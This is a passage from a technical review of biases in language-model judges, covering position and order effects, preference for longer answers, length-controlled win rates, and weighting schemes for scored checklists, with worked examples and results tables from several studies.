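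The tie rule discards many verdicts. If the two calls vary independently, A wins both with probability 0.28 and B wins both with probability 0.13, so 59% of such comparisons end in a tie. Even without position bias, 48% would be ties, because the answers are close and the judge is inconsistent. With or without position bias, A wins 69% of the comparisons that produce a winner, so the rule removes the position effect from those comparisons.

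A tie can therefore mean that the judge found the answers equally good or that it chose the same position twice. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* counts these outcomes separately, which is useful because only the second is a fault in the judge. Leaving out all ties can make a judge look better than it is. Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with experts 85% of the time, but they used only 859 of 1,343 votes for this figure, having excluded ties and verdicts that changed with the order.

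Judging both orders doubles the computation and often improves accuracy only slightly. Wang and colleagues compared two ways of using six GPT-4 calls on each question. With all six calls in one order, GPT-4's verdict matched the majority verdict of three people 60.9% of the time. With three calls in each order, it matched 62.5% of the time, a difference of about one question in 80. For the TDMs, averaging both orders changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points.

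Disagreement between the calls may be more useful as a warning that the judge is wrong. Wang and colleagues used it to select 16 of the 80 questions for people to decide, which raised GPT-4's accuracy from 62.5% to 73.8%. The people's majority verdict was also the answer key, so those 16 answers were counted as correct by definition. The gain of nine questions implies that GPT-4 had been wrong on about 9 of the 16, compared with 21 of the other 64.

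### Errors that survive the swap

Averaging over both orders cancels position effects, because they help A in one order and B in the other, but it does not cancel an error that favors the same answer in both orders. Suppose the judge in the example also gives too much weight to a friendly tone, which adds 1 in B's favor. A's apparent advantage falls from 0.4 to −0.6. A then wins with probability 0.60 when first and 0.17 when second, an average of 0.38, so the judge favors B overall even though A is the better answer.

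Swapping the order of the answers also doesn't help when a judge is wrong about which facts matter. A judge that gives equal weight to every fact about the last train will prefer the answer without the departure time in either order. Nor does swapping help with a detection failure if the judge overlooks the same false fact both times.

Lukassen and colleagues found that the accuracy of a typical 2026 language-model judge fell from 97% to 30% when the better answer was rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. These judges had hardly any position bias. Some of the rewriting may have made the answers less clear, which would justify part of the fall.

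The order of two answers can affect which topics a judge emphasises. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two answers about business etiquette in Japan. When GPT-3.5's answer came first, GPT-4 preferred it, citing its coverage of dress code and language, which Vicuna's answer left out. When Vicuna's answer came first, GPT-4 preferred that one, citing its advice on titles, eye contact and styles of communication. Each answer did cover topics that the other lacked. GPT-4 may have weighed the topics differently in the two orders, or it may have favoured the first answer and then cited topics that supported that choice.

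The standard correction counts this comparison as a tie. That is fairer than either verdict, but someone would still have to decide whether a business traveler to Japan needs advice about clothes more than advice about titles.

### Order effects with only one answer

A pointwise grading prompt contains only one answer, but it still lists scores and criteria in some order. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested both the order of the scores and the order of the criteria with six open models in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*

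They first rearranged the descriptions of the scores in a five-point rubric, so that the description of a 5 might come first or in the middle. Across ten arrangements, each score appeared twice in every position, so a judge that ignored position would choose the score in each position 20% of the time. When grading news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the score in the last position 31.4% of the time and the one in the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the one in the first 27.8% of the time. Telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference. Adding worked examples for the two ends of the scale reduced the bias by about a third.

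*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) recommends listing the scores from highest to lowest, or labelling them with letters or Roman numerals. But the models that Xu and colleagues tested were biased in different directions, so a layout that reduces one judge's bias could increase another's.

When a judge scored several criteria in one reply, a criterion's place in the list also significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 tests. The largest difference between a criterion's scores in its best and worst positions was 0.80 points on a five-point scale. This is consistent with the anchoring that Stureborg and colleagues found. In the rubric formula, the order changes v, the verdict on a criterion, so fixing the weights does not prevent this effect. Order can also matter when a model compares the importance of two criteria, which is a problem for the scored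 checklists described later.

Xu and colleagues also ranked four answers to each question, once with the scores in a fixed order and once averaged over ten orders. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of questions, depending on the judge and the dataset. Some of these changes may only be broken ties. A fixed order gives mostly whole-number scores, so two answers can easily tie for first place, and averaging over ten orders usually separates them.

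Averaging scores over different orders brought them closer to human ratings mainly for judges with a strong bias. Random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones, and three orders gave 70% of the improvement that ten gave. Scoring each criterion in a separate call, as Sunkavalli did with the student essays, avoids the effect of criterion order, but the judge still reads the score descriptions in some order.

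## Preference for longer answers

Swapping the order of two answers cancels the effect of position but not of length. Length is also harder to dismiss as irrelevant to quality, because longer answers often have better content. A longer answer may cover more of what the user needs, or it may just repeat itself. Counting how often the longer answer wins therefore doesn't show whether a judge has a length bias or is rewarding better answers.

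### More information or just more words

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of an answer's length from the effect of how much information it contains. They had GPT-4 Turbo answer 805 everyday requests in several ways, then compare each version with its own ordinary answers. Comprehensive answers won 66% of the comparisons and brief ones won 16%. But when the team pasted the same answer three times in a row, it lost to the single copy more often than it won. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also did badly. In this experiment, GPT-4 Turbo seems to have rewarded the extra information in longer answers more than the length itself.

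Correlations between length and score can mislead for the same reason. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 24 Taiwanese exam questions and graded all the answers, usually with a rubric that included the official solution. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with a typical rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 depending on the judge. But the two models had almost the same average score (0.875 and 0.868 out of 1), even though Sonnet's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's.

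Lin concludes that the judges rewarded answers for meeting more of the criteria, which usually takes more words. That is plausible, but with only two models, a small bonus for length could have hidden a small difference in quality.

### The repetitive-list test of 2023

Zheng and colleagues tested whether judges prefer answers that are longer but contain no more information. They took 23 model answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding anything new, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. A list of five points became a list of ten, with each point made twice. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer to the original.

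GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). All three correctly declared a tie when the two answers were identical. The test doesn't show whether the two weaker judges missed the repeated points or noticed them and still gave more weight to the longer list. All three models are now obsolete, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

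### Predicting the verdict at equal length

The 805 requests come from the AlpacaEval benchmark. For each request, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answer with its own answer, and the model's score is its average probability of winning. The designers randomised the order of the answers but initially didn't correct for length, because people also tended to prefer longer answers. As a result, developers could raise a model's score just by making it write more.

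Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected for this with a logistic regression. It predicts the judge's verdict from three terms:

P(tested model wins) = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ]

Here logistic(z) is 1 / (1 + e^−z), as in the model of position bias. The terms are:

- The model term, θₘ − θ_b, is the general advantage of the tested model m over the baseline b.
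- The length term depends on d, the tested answer's length minus the baseline answer's, and on s, the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so the first extra paragraph counts for more than the tenth.
- The instruction term allows for the difficulty of each request, γₓ, which may affect the two models differently.

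After fitting the regression, the team sets the length term to zero, predicts the verdict on every request again and averages the predictions. The average is the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

Suppose a model has a general disadvantage of −0.2 and a length coefficient of 0.8. The invented figures below show two requests.

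| | Travel advice | Maths problem |
|---|---|---|
| Model term | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Extra length, in standard deviations | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Length term, 0.8 × tanh(extra length) | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Instruction term | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Chance of winning | 67% | 47% |
| Chance of winning with the length term at zero | 52% | 38% |

The raw win rate is 57%, which puts the model ahead of the baseline. The length-controlled rate is 45%, which puts it behind.

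To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told models to answer with as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible.

| Model | Win rate | Concise | No instruction | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Raw | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1 | Length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

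The spread between the three versions fell from 25% to 10% of the score, averaged over the models tested, but Claude 2.1 could still gain 5 points by writing longer answers.

The correction also brought the ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase was just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold (p = 0.07). One older version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters against the baseline's 2,049, moved up 20 places.

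### Credit that the correction removes

Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes users want to compare models as if their answers were equally long. This is reasonable if the extra length is padding, but if it contains something useful, the correction takes away credit the model deserved.

The regression can't separate these cases because it estimates φ partly from whether a model does better on the requests where its answers are relatively long. A model that writes more where it has more knowledge will show this pattern, and the length term will capture part of the effect of that knowledge.

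The team demonstrated the problem by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the poor results to the answers' short length and raised the rate to 25.9%. Adding a penalty for large values of φ reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

Hu, Song and colleagues compared the correction with human preferences. The table shows how often different versions of GPT-4 Turbo's answers beat its ordinary answers.

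| Instruction to GPT-4 Turbo | People | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

In all three cases the raw score was within about 5 points of the human score, and correcting for length moved it further away. People liked the last version best, but the length-controlled score put it slightly behind the ordinary answers.

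This is compatible with the improved match to Chatbot Arena. Correcting for length may improve the ranking of 38 models, some of which had probably learned to write long answers, but still give the wrong score to one good model that adds detail when asked. People may also like length for its own sake, so their votes don't prove that the longer answers deserved to win.

The regression also can't distinguish important points from unimportant ones. Suppose two models each add 50 words to an answer about the last train to the airport. One warns that the train doesn't run on Sundays, and the other describes the history of the line. The length difference d is the same, so if φ is also the same, both answers get the same correction. The regression therefore corrects for a vital warning as much as for padding with true but peripheral points, which can dilute a false key fact in claim-by-claim grading.

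### Matching lengths or charging for them

Hu, Song and colleagues propose comparing each answer with a reference of similar length. They had GPT-4 Turbo write reference answers in five bands, from 0–200 words to 800–1,000 words. When people and the judge compared answers within the same band, the win rates they gave differed by only about 1 point.

But this agreement was measured on a different set of comparisons. People preferred the detailed answers 61.6% of the time against the ordinary references and 56.0% against references of similar length. The method also doesn't penalise rambling, because it compares a rambling answer with an equally long one.

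A team can instead fix the length before judging. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, four models summarised 200 science articles from the Guardian, and the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. The researchers then limited each summary to about 10% of the article's length. A program counted the words and sent the summary back for revision until it met the limit. The longer summary then won 57% of the time, although the average length gap between winner and loser had shrunk from 13 or 14 words to about 1.

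The remaining preference probably reflects content, since a one-word difference in length is unlikely to explain it. However, the revisions changed content as well as length, and no people judged the summaries, so the original 74% preference may have been partly justified. A fixed length limit at least makes every model choose what to leave out, which suits summaries better than open questions.

Some medical benchmarks simply charge for length. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula used for HealthBench Professional, which grades medical answers against rubrics:

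adjusted score = s − 0.0000294 × (ℓ − 2,000)

Here, s is the rubric score, from 0 to 1, and ℓ is the answer's length in characters. A 4,000-character answer loses 5.9 points out of 100, and a 1,000-character answer gains 2.9.

The adjustment can change how much a model seems to have improved. In *MeditronFO* (2026), extra medical training raised a model's HealthBench score from 39.4 to 49.3, but the model's answers also grew from 3,250 to 5,061 characters. The adjustment reduced the gain from 10.0 points to 4.6. The formula can't show whether the other 5.4 points came from padding or from useful advice.

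Very short answers can be worse. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system tested on HealthBench Professional, reports an average score of 0.47 for answers under 2,000 characters and 0.68 for those between 2,000 and 3,000. The shorter answers scored lower because they left out necessary content, and the bonus for brevity is far too small to make up for that.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) adjusts scores for length but sensibly gives zero to any answer with a safety-critical error, however short the answer is.

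### Five judges on padded and shortened answers

All these corrections change the texts or the scores. In the April 2026 paper *Judging the Judges*, Soumik instead tested whether changing the judge's prompt or procedure could reduce length bias and other biases, using the same five judges that compared markdown with plain prose.

For the first set of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding new facts. A fair judge should call these pairs ties or slightly prefer the original. For the second set, a program cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, from an average of 485 words to 182. The longer answer in these pairs is more complete, so the judge should choose it.

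Testing a judge on both the shortened and the padded pairs shows whether it prefers longer answers or more complete ones. A judge that always picks the longer answer gets every shortened pair right and every padded pair wrong.

Soumik compared nine procedures, including the basic prompt. The main alternatives were:

- judging both orders and declaring a tie if the verdicts differ
- scoring five criteria before choosing a winner
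- reasoning step by step before the verdict
- combining all three

The table shows the preference for length on the padded pairs, measured as the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. The last column gives the share of shortened pairs in which the judge chose the complete answer.

| Judge | Basic prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Combined | Complete answer chosen, basic prompt |
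|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the basic prompt, three of the five judges favoured longer answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards concise ones. When one answer in a pair had been shortened, Claude and GPT-4o still almost always chose the complete one, so they could apparently tell filler from content. Claude slightly penalised the filler, but its score of −0.12 is a difference of only 6 pairs out of 50, which could be chance.

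The corrections mostly strengthened the preference for longer answers. The combined procedure reduced this preference only in Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it made Claude, which had leaned towards concise answers, lean towards long ones. Soumik found no procedure that reduced length bias in all the judges. Prompting a judge to examine accuracy, completeness and reasoning depth may lead it to rate elaborate answers more highly.

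The same procedures often improved the judges' agreement with people. The next table shows how often each judge's verdict matched the human one on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues created.

| Judge | Basic prompt | Both orders | Five criteria | Step-by-step reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
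| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined procedure had the best result of all, at about $0.001 per comparison, a fifteenth of Claude's cost. Some of the gain for Flash and Llama may come from ties. People called 24% of the comparisons ties, while Flash called 4% ties with the basic prompt and 16% with the combined procedure. Ties can't explain Claude's gain, because Claude called fewer of them than before.

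In each of the 200 LLMBar cases, one answer is better, so a tie is always wrong. Judging each pair in both orders lowered all five judges' accuracy on these cases, by 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points. A correction that helps with close comparisons can therefore reduce accuracy when the right answer is clear.

In 16 of the 50 padded pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. Soumik scored these pairs by actual length, but they don't test a preference for padding as intended. No human checked whether the elaboration in the other pairs was useless, and some readers might have found it helpful. The paper also still states that all the judges preferred concise answers, a claim apparently left over from an earlier analysis that confused an answer's position with its length.

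### Conflicting results for newer judges

*Reliability without Validity*, from June 2026, reports almost no length bias in 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. The researchers say length bias has fallen substantially since 2023, but caution that they used only one prompt and one measure.

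These figures are surprisingly low. Better answers tend to be somewhat longer, so even a perfect judge should show some correlation. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which strongly preferred padded answers in Soumik's test, scored 0.0011 and 0.0025. The difference between the tests may come from the material, but combining the two orders of each pair might also have cancelled the effect.

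Two studies from November 2026 found that length still affects judges' choices. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, compares their preference for longer answers with people's. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did, and Llama 3.3 70B by 9.9, while two small models favoured them by about 2 points less. When people called a comparison a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. This figure ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish, so a judge checked in one language may behave differently in another.

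*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how the same judge ranked different answers to the same medical question. In one dataset, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, and in six-turn conversations the difference was 3.00 places. The analysis controls for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared, but not for how much useful content it contained. Longer answers may deserve some of this advantage, because omissions in medical answers can be dangerous.

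### Telling a judge to ignore length

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends telling the judge to penalise unnecessary length. None of Soumik's procedures included this instruction, so those results don't show whether it works. Similar instructions made little difference on average when Xu and colleagues tried them against order effects and when Ji and colleagues tried them against the influence of style.

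The best evidence of overcorrection comes from reward models, which score answers to guide another model's training. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested how often five of them chose a correct maths solution over an incorrect one. An older model, DeBERTa, was right 84% of the time when the correct solution was verbose and 50% when it was concise. The other four had the opposite problem. The worst affected, from the Allen Institute for AI, was right 81% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 56% when it was verbose.

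A correction for the influence of length raised that 56% to 76% and left the 81% almost unchanged. It also reduced DeBERTa to 47% on verbose solutions and 46% on concise ones, no better than guessing. DeBERTa's judgments had apparently depended mostly on length, and with that bias removed it had little ability to recognise a correct answer.

Telling a judge to penalise length would also be wrong if it already does so. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Penalizing Length* that automatic measures of translation quality, including language model judges, reported too many errors as translations got longer, even when the translations were error-free. Given several translations of the same text, the measures tended to prefer the shorter ones.

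Soumik's two sets of pairs would be a good test of whether the instruction works on a particular judge. If it does, the judge should stop preferring padded answers and still choose the complete answer over the shortened one. A judge that starts to prefer the shortened answers has overcorrected.

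## Setting the weights outside the judge with scored checklists

A prompt that tells a judge what to ignore, or what to treat as essential, still leaves the weighing to the judge. A scored checklist instead uses a fixed formula to combine the judge's verdicts on each criterion. The weights come from experts, from a model that assigns them directly, or from a model that compares the criteria two at a time. In published experiments, better weights typically add a few percentage points of accuracy, while better criteria or a more accurate judge often add far more. If the judge checks a criterion badly, that criterion can have much less effect on the score than the designer intended.

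### Weights from experts and from models

HealthBench, a medical benchmark, takes its weights from doctors. It has 5,000 clinical conversations and about 48,000 criteria that clinicians wrote, according to Gunjal and colleagues. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not do. An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could earn.

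Expert weights are expensive because each new question needs its own criteria. If all the texts are of one kind, a designer can set the weights once. *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a judge that compares simulated court judgments with real ones. The outcome has a weight of 0.35, the amounts of money 0.25, the allocation of liability 0.20, and the legal basis and the handling of multiple parties or claims 0.10 each. A simulated judgment whose outcome is entirely wrong could in principle still earn 65% of the marks.

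The cheapest method is to have a model write the criteria and label their importance. Gunjal and colleagues did this with GPT-4o for medical questions. In one example, a patient has dangerously acidic blood, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria (the formula and the safe dose), three important ones, one optional one and one "pitfall" (a mistake to avoid). Pitfalls have a weight of 0.9.

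Suppose an answer applies the formula, uses the patient's data correctly, explains the test results and then recommends all 780. It meets one essential, one important and one optional criterion, so it scores (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3) / 5.3, or 0.38. With equal weights it would score 3/7, or 0.43. The recommended dose is more than five times too high, but the weights lower the score by only 0.05. A rule like the one Fox and colleagues used for clinical notes, where a single missing critical fact triggers a warning, would flag this answer.

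### A fixed sum or the judge's own total

Gunjal and colleagues compared explicit and implicit aggregation by training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with each. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini scored them by one of the two methods, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. The implicit score was a single rating from 1 to 10.

The implicit version did best overall. Compared with training on ratings from a judge that had no rubric, it improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Both figures are relative to the starting score.

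This doesn't show that a judge chooses better weights than a formula, because the two versions differ in more than their weights. For example, a rating from 1 to 10 can reward partial success, unlike a yes-or-no verdict. The formula also used the same four numbers for every question, and Gunjal and colleagues suggest that learned or adjustable weights might do better.

The importance labels may not have mattered much. When the team removed them, the trained model scored 38.8% on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, compared with 37.2% with the labels, a difference that could easily be noise. Training on the essential criteria alone gave 34.9%, so the less important criteria seem to have been useful.

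### Comparing criteria two at a time

A model that assigns every weight in one reply has to rank all the criteria and put a number on each. Anchoring to the earlier numbers may also distort the later ones. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, propose a simpler task for the model, which they call Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW):

1. The model sees the user's request, the full rubric and two highlighted criteria, but no answers. It picks the criterion that should carry more weight, or neither.
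2. It repeats the comparison with the two criteria in the opposite order. A preference counts only if both replies agree.
3. A program fills in a matrix with one row and one column per criterion. An entry is α if the row's criterion is more important than the column's, 1/α if it is less important, and 1 if neither is or the two replies disagree. The designer fixes α at a number above 1.
4. The program calculates the matrix's principal eigenvector, which gives the weights.
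5. The program checks whether the comparisons are consistent. If they aren't, the model redoes them once with its earlier replies and reasons in the prompt, and the program keeps the new matrix only if it is more consistent.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the need for weights with a question about the capital of France. One answer correctly says Paris. The other is wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing. Suppose the rubric contains just these three criteria, and the model ranks the correct answer above the other two and treats those two as equal. The matrix is then:

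| | Correct answer | Heading | Friendly closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | α | α |
| Heading | 1/α | 1 | 1 |
| Friendly closing | 1/α | 1 | 1 |

An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales. With α = 3, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Multiplying the first row by these weights gives 0.6 + 3 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.8, which is three times 0.6. The second row gives 0.6/3 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6, which is three times 0.2. The matrix multiplies each weight by the same number, 3, called the eigenvalue.

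| | Equal weights | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the correct answer | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Weight of each extra | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Score of the plain, correct answer | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Score of the polished, wrong answer | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The wrong answer wins by two to one with equal weights, ties with the correct answer at α = 2, and loses at α = 3. The model supplied the order of importance and made the same comparisons in the last two columns, so the designer's choice of α determined the result.

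With m extras of equal importance, the correct answer wins only if α is greater than m. With α = 3, adding a third extra, such as a map, would bring back the tie. This is the same weakness that let optional details outweigh the departure time of the last train.

The designer also influences the order by instructing the model, in the comparison prompt, to rank anything the user explicitly asked for above general quality, and specific requirements above duplicates and vague criteria.

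### Comparisons that don't fit together

Suppose the model also rates the heading as more important than the closing. With α = 3, the correct answer should have three times the weight of the heading, and the heading three times the weight of the closing. The correct answer should then have nine times the weight of the closing, but the matrix entry for that pair is three, so no weights can satisfy all three comparisons. The eigenvector gives compromise weights of 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14, which keep the criteria in the right order.

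The eigenvalue shows how much the comparisons conflict. For K criteria, it equals K when the comparisons fit together perfectly and is larger otherwise. The consistency index is

CI = (eigenvalue − K) / (K − 1)

For this ranking, the eigenvalue is 3.14 and the index is 0.07. If the model contradicts itself by ranking the correct answer above the heading, the heading above the closing and the closing above the correct answer, the eigenvalue rises to 4.33 and the index to 0.67. All three weights are then equal, so the comparisons don't show which criterion matters more. ICW divides the index by its average for random matrices of the same size, and the model redoes the comparisons if the result is above a threshold.

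For K criteria, each round takes K(K − 1) calls, or 42 for 7 criteria and 380 for 20. But the weights depend only on the request and the rubric, so one set can be reused for every answer to that request.

### Gains on six benchmarks

Yang and colleagues tested the weights on six benchmarks that pair a better and a worse answer to each request. GPT-4.1 compared the criteria, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite checked each answer against them. All the methods used the same criteria and verdicts, so only the weights differed.

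*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the rival methods, which corrects for overlap between criteria but ignores their importance. If several criteria tend to pass or fail together, equal weights count nearly the same thing several times. The method uses the correlations between verdicts to reduce this. For example, if three criteria vary equally and correlate with each other at 0.9, each gets about 0.6 times the weight of an unrelated criterion, so together they count as about 1.8 criteria instead of 3.

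| Benchmark | Equal weights | Model assigns weights directly | Overlap correction | ICW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 77.2% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.5% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 72.3% | 74.4% | 76.2% |

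ICW had the highest accuracy on all six. Its gain over equal weights averaged 2.6 percentage points and was at most 4.2 points, which Yang and colleagues report as 5.79%, relative to the starting accuracy. Assigning weights directly gained only 0.2 points on average. When the model made all the comparisons in a single reply, the average gain was 0.9 points, so most of the benefit seems to come from considering one pair at a time.

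The overlap correction gained 1.7 points on average, nearly two-thirds as much as ICW, without using any information about importance. ICW's prompt also ranks duplicates low, so part of its gain may come from less double counting.

Yang and colleagues chose α and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, which may inflate the results. But the value of α seems to matter little, because every value of 2 or more that they tried beat the overlap correction on average across four of the benchmarks.

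On JudgeBench, accuracy depended far more on which model produced the verdicts v in the rubric formula than on the weights w. With equal weights, switching the model that checked the criteria from GPT-4.1-mini to Gemini 3.5 Flash raised accuracy from 58.9% to 80.2%. ICW added 1.8 points with GPT-4.1-mini and 2.8 with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Training on the weighted scores

Small gains in ranking answers might matter more in training, where a model learns from thousands of scores. Yang and colleagues trained three small models on real user requests and used GPT-4.1-mini to check the criteria. The table shows the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

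| Model | Before training | Trained with equal weights | Trained with ICW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.1% | 33.8% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.1% | 43.7% | 46.4% |

The paper highlights a 40.87% improvement for the smallest model over its untrained version. But compared with training on equal weights, ICW improved the win rate by 23% in relative terms for this model, and by 11% and 6% for the other two.

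GPT-4.1 both set the weights for training and judged the final tests. If it overrates some quality, both the training and the tests will reward that quality. The results show that the models came closer to GPT-4.1's preferences, which may differ from those of the models' users.

### Evidence that the formula matters little

In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and changed only how a program combined them. In the simplest scheme, a model rated the importance of each criterion from 1 to 5, and the program took a weighted average. The other schemes added the overlap correction, or grouped related criteria and combined the scores group by group.

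| Scheme | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge | Llama 3.1 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Importance ratings | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| Importance ratings in groups | 72.6% | 71.3% |
| With overlap correction | 72.2% | 73.3% |
| In groups, with overlap correction | 72.5% | 71.3% |

Qian and colleagues conclude that elaborate formulas add little once the criteria are fixed. This is compatible with the ICW results, because even their simplest scheme weights criteria by importance. They didn't test equal weights, so their experiment can't show whether importance ratings help.

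The failure of the overlap correction is harder to explain. Shen and colleagues found that the correction helped on criteria that models had generated and refined. With GPT-4o as the judge, accuracy on 10,200 human preferences was 71.2% with equal weights, 72.6% with weights from a model and 73.7% with the correction. With so many comparisons, the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. The results may differ because Qian and colleagues built their test set from criteria written by experts, who probably repeat themselves less than models do, which would leave less overlap to correct.

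Qian and colleagues also found that the judges' verdicts on individual criteria were often wrong, which no choice of weights can make up for. They edited good answers so that each violated exactly one criterion, then had the judges check every criterion separately. DeepSeek identified the violated criterion, and no others, in only 27% of cases, and Llama in 34%.

### Whether splitting the evaluation helps at all

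Weights are useful only if splitting the evaluation into criteria makes sense. *DnA-Eval* (Li, 2025) reports improvements of up to 39.6% from having judges assess separate aspects and then combining the results. Such gains depend heavily on the baseline. A judge with a checklist usually gets more detailed instructions and more calls than a judge that gives one verdict, and either could improve the grading without any splitting.

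Qian and colleagues used the same judge to compare a direct verdict with several checklists. For the middle column below, a model wrote the checklist from the question alone. For the last column, they built the checklist with their own method, which splits broad criteria into narrower ones, rejects unclear or overlapping ones, and tests the rest on six sample answers of varying quality.

| Benchmark | Direct verdict | Checklist from the question | Refined checklist |
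|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 63.1% | 58.6% | 64.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 61.2% | 60.5% | 64.3% |
| RewardBench, chat | 87.2% | 82.4% | 89.4% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 58.1% | 64.5% | 68.2% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 52.9% | 56.3% | 55.6% |
| RewardBench 2, focus | 79.8% | 80.3% | 85.6% |

The simple checklist raised accuracy on three benchmarks and lowered it on the other three, and its average of 67.1% was the same as the direct verdict's. The refined checklist averaged 71.2%, so splitting the evaluation into criteria improved overall accuracy only when the criteria were better.

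The kind of task explains some of the variation. A checklist can remind a judge of explicit instructions it might overlook. But JudgeBench contains problems in maths, coding and reasoning, where the judge needs to know which solution is right, and a list of general qualities may only distract it. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, GPT-4o chose the better JudgeBench answer 55.6% of the time without a checklist and 42.9% with one it had written from the question alone, which is worse than guessing.

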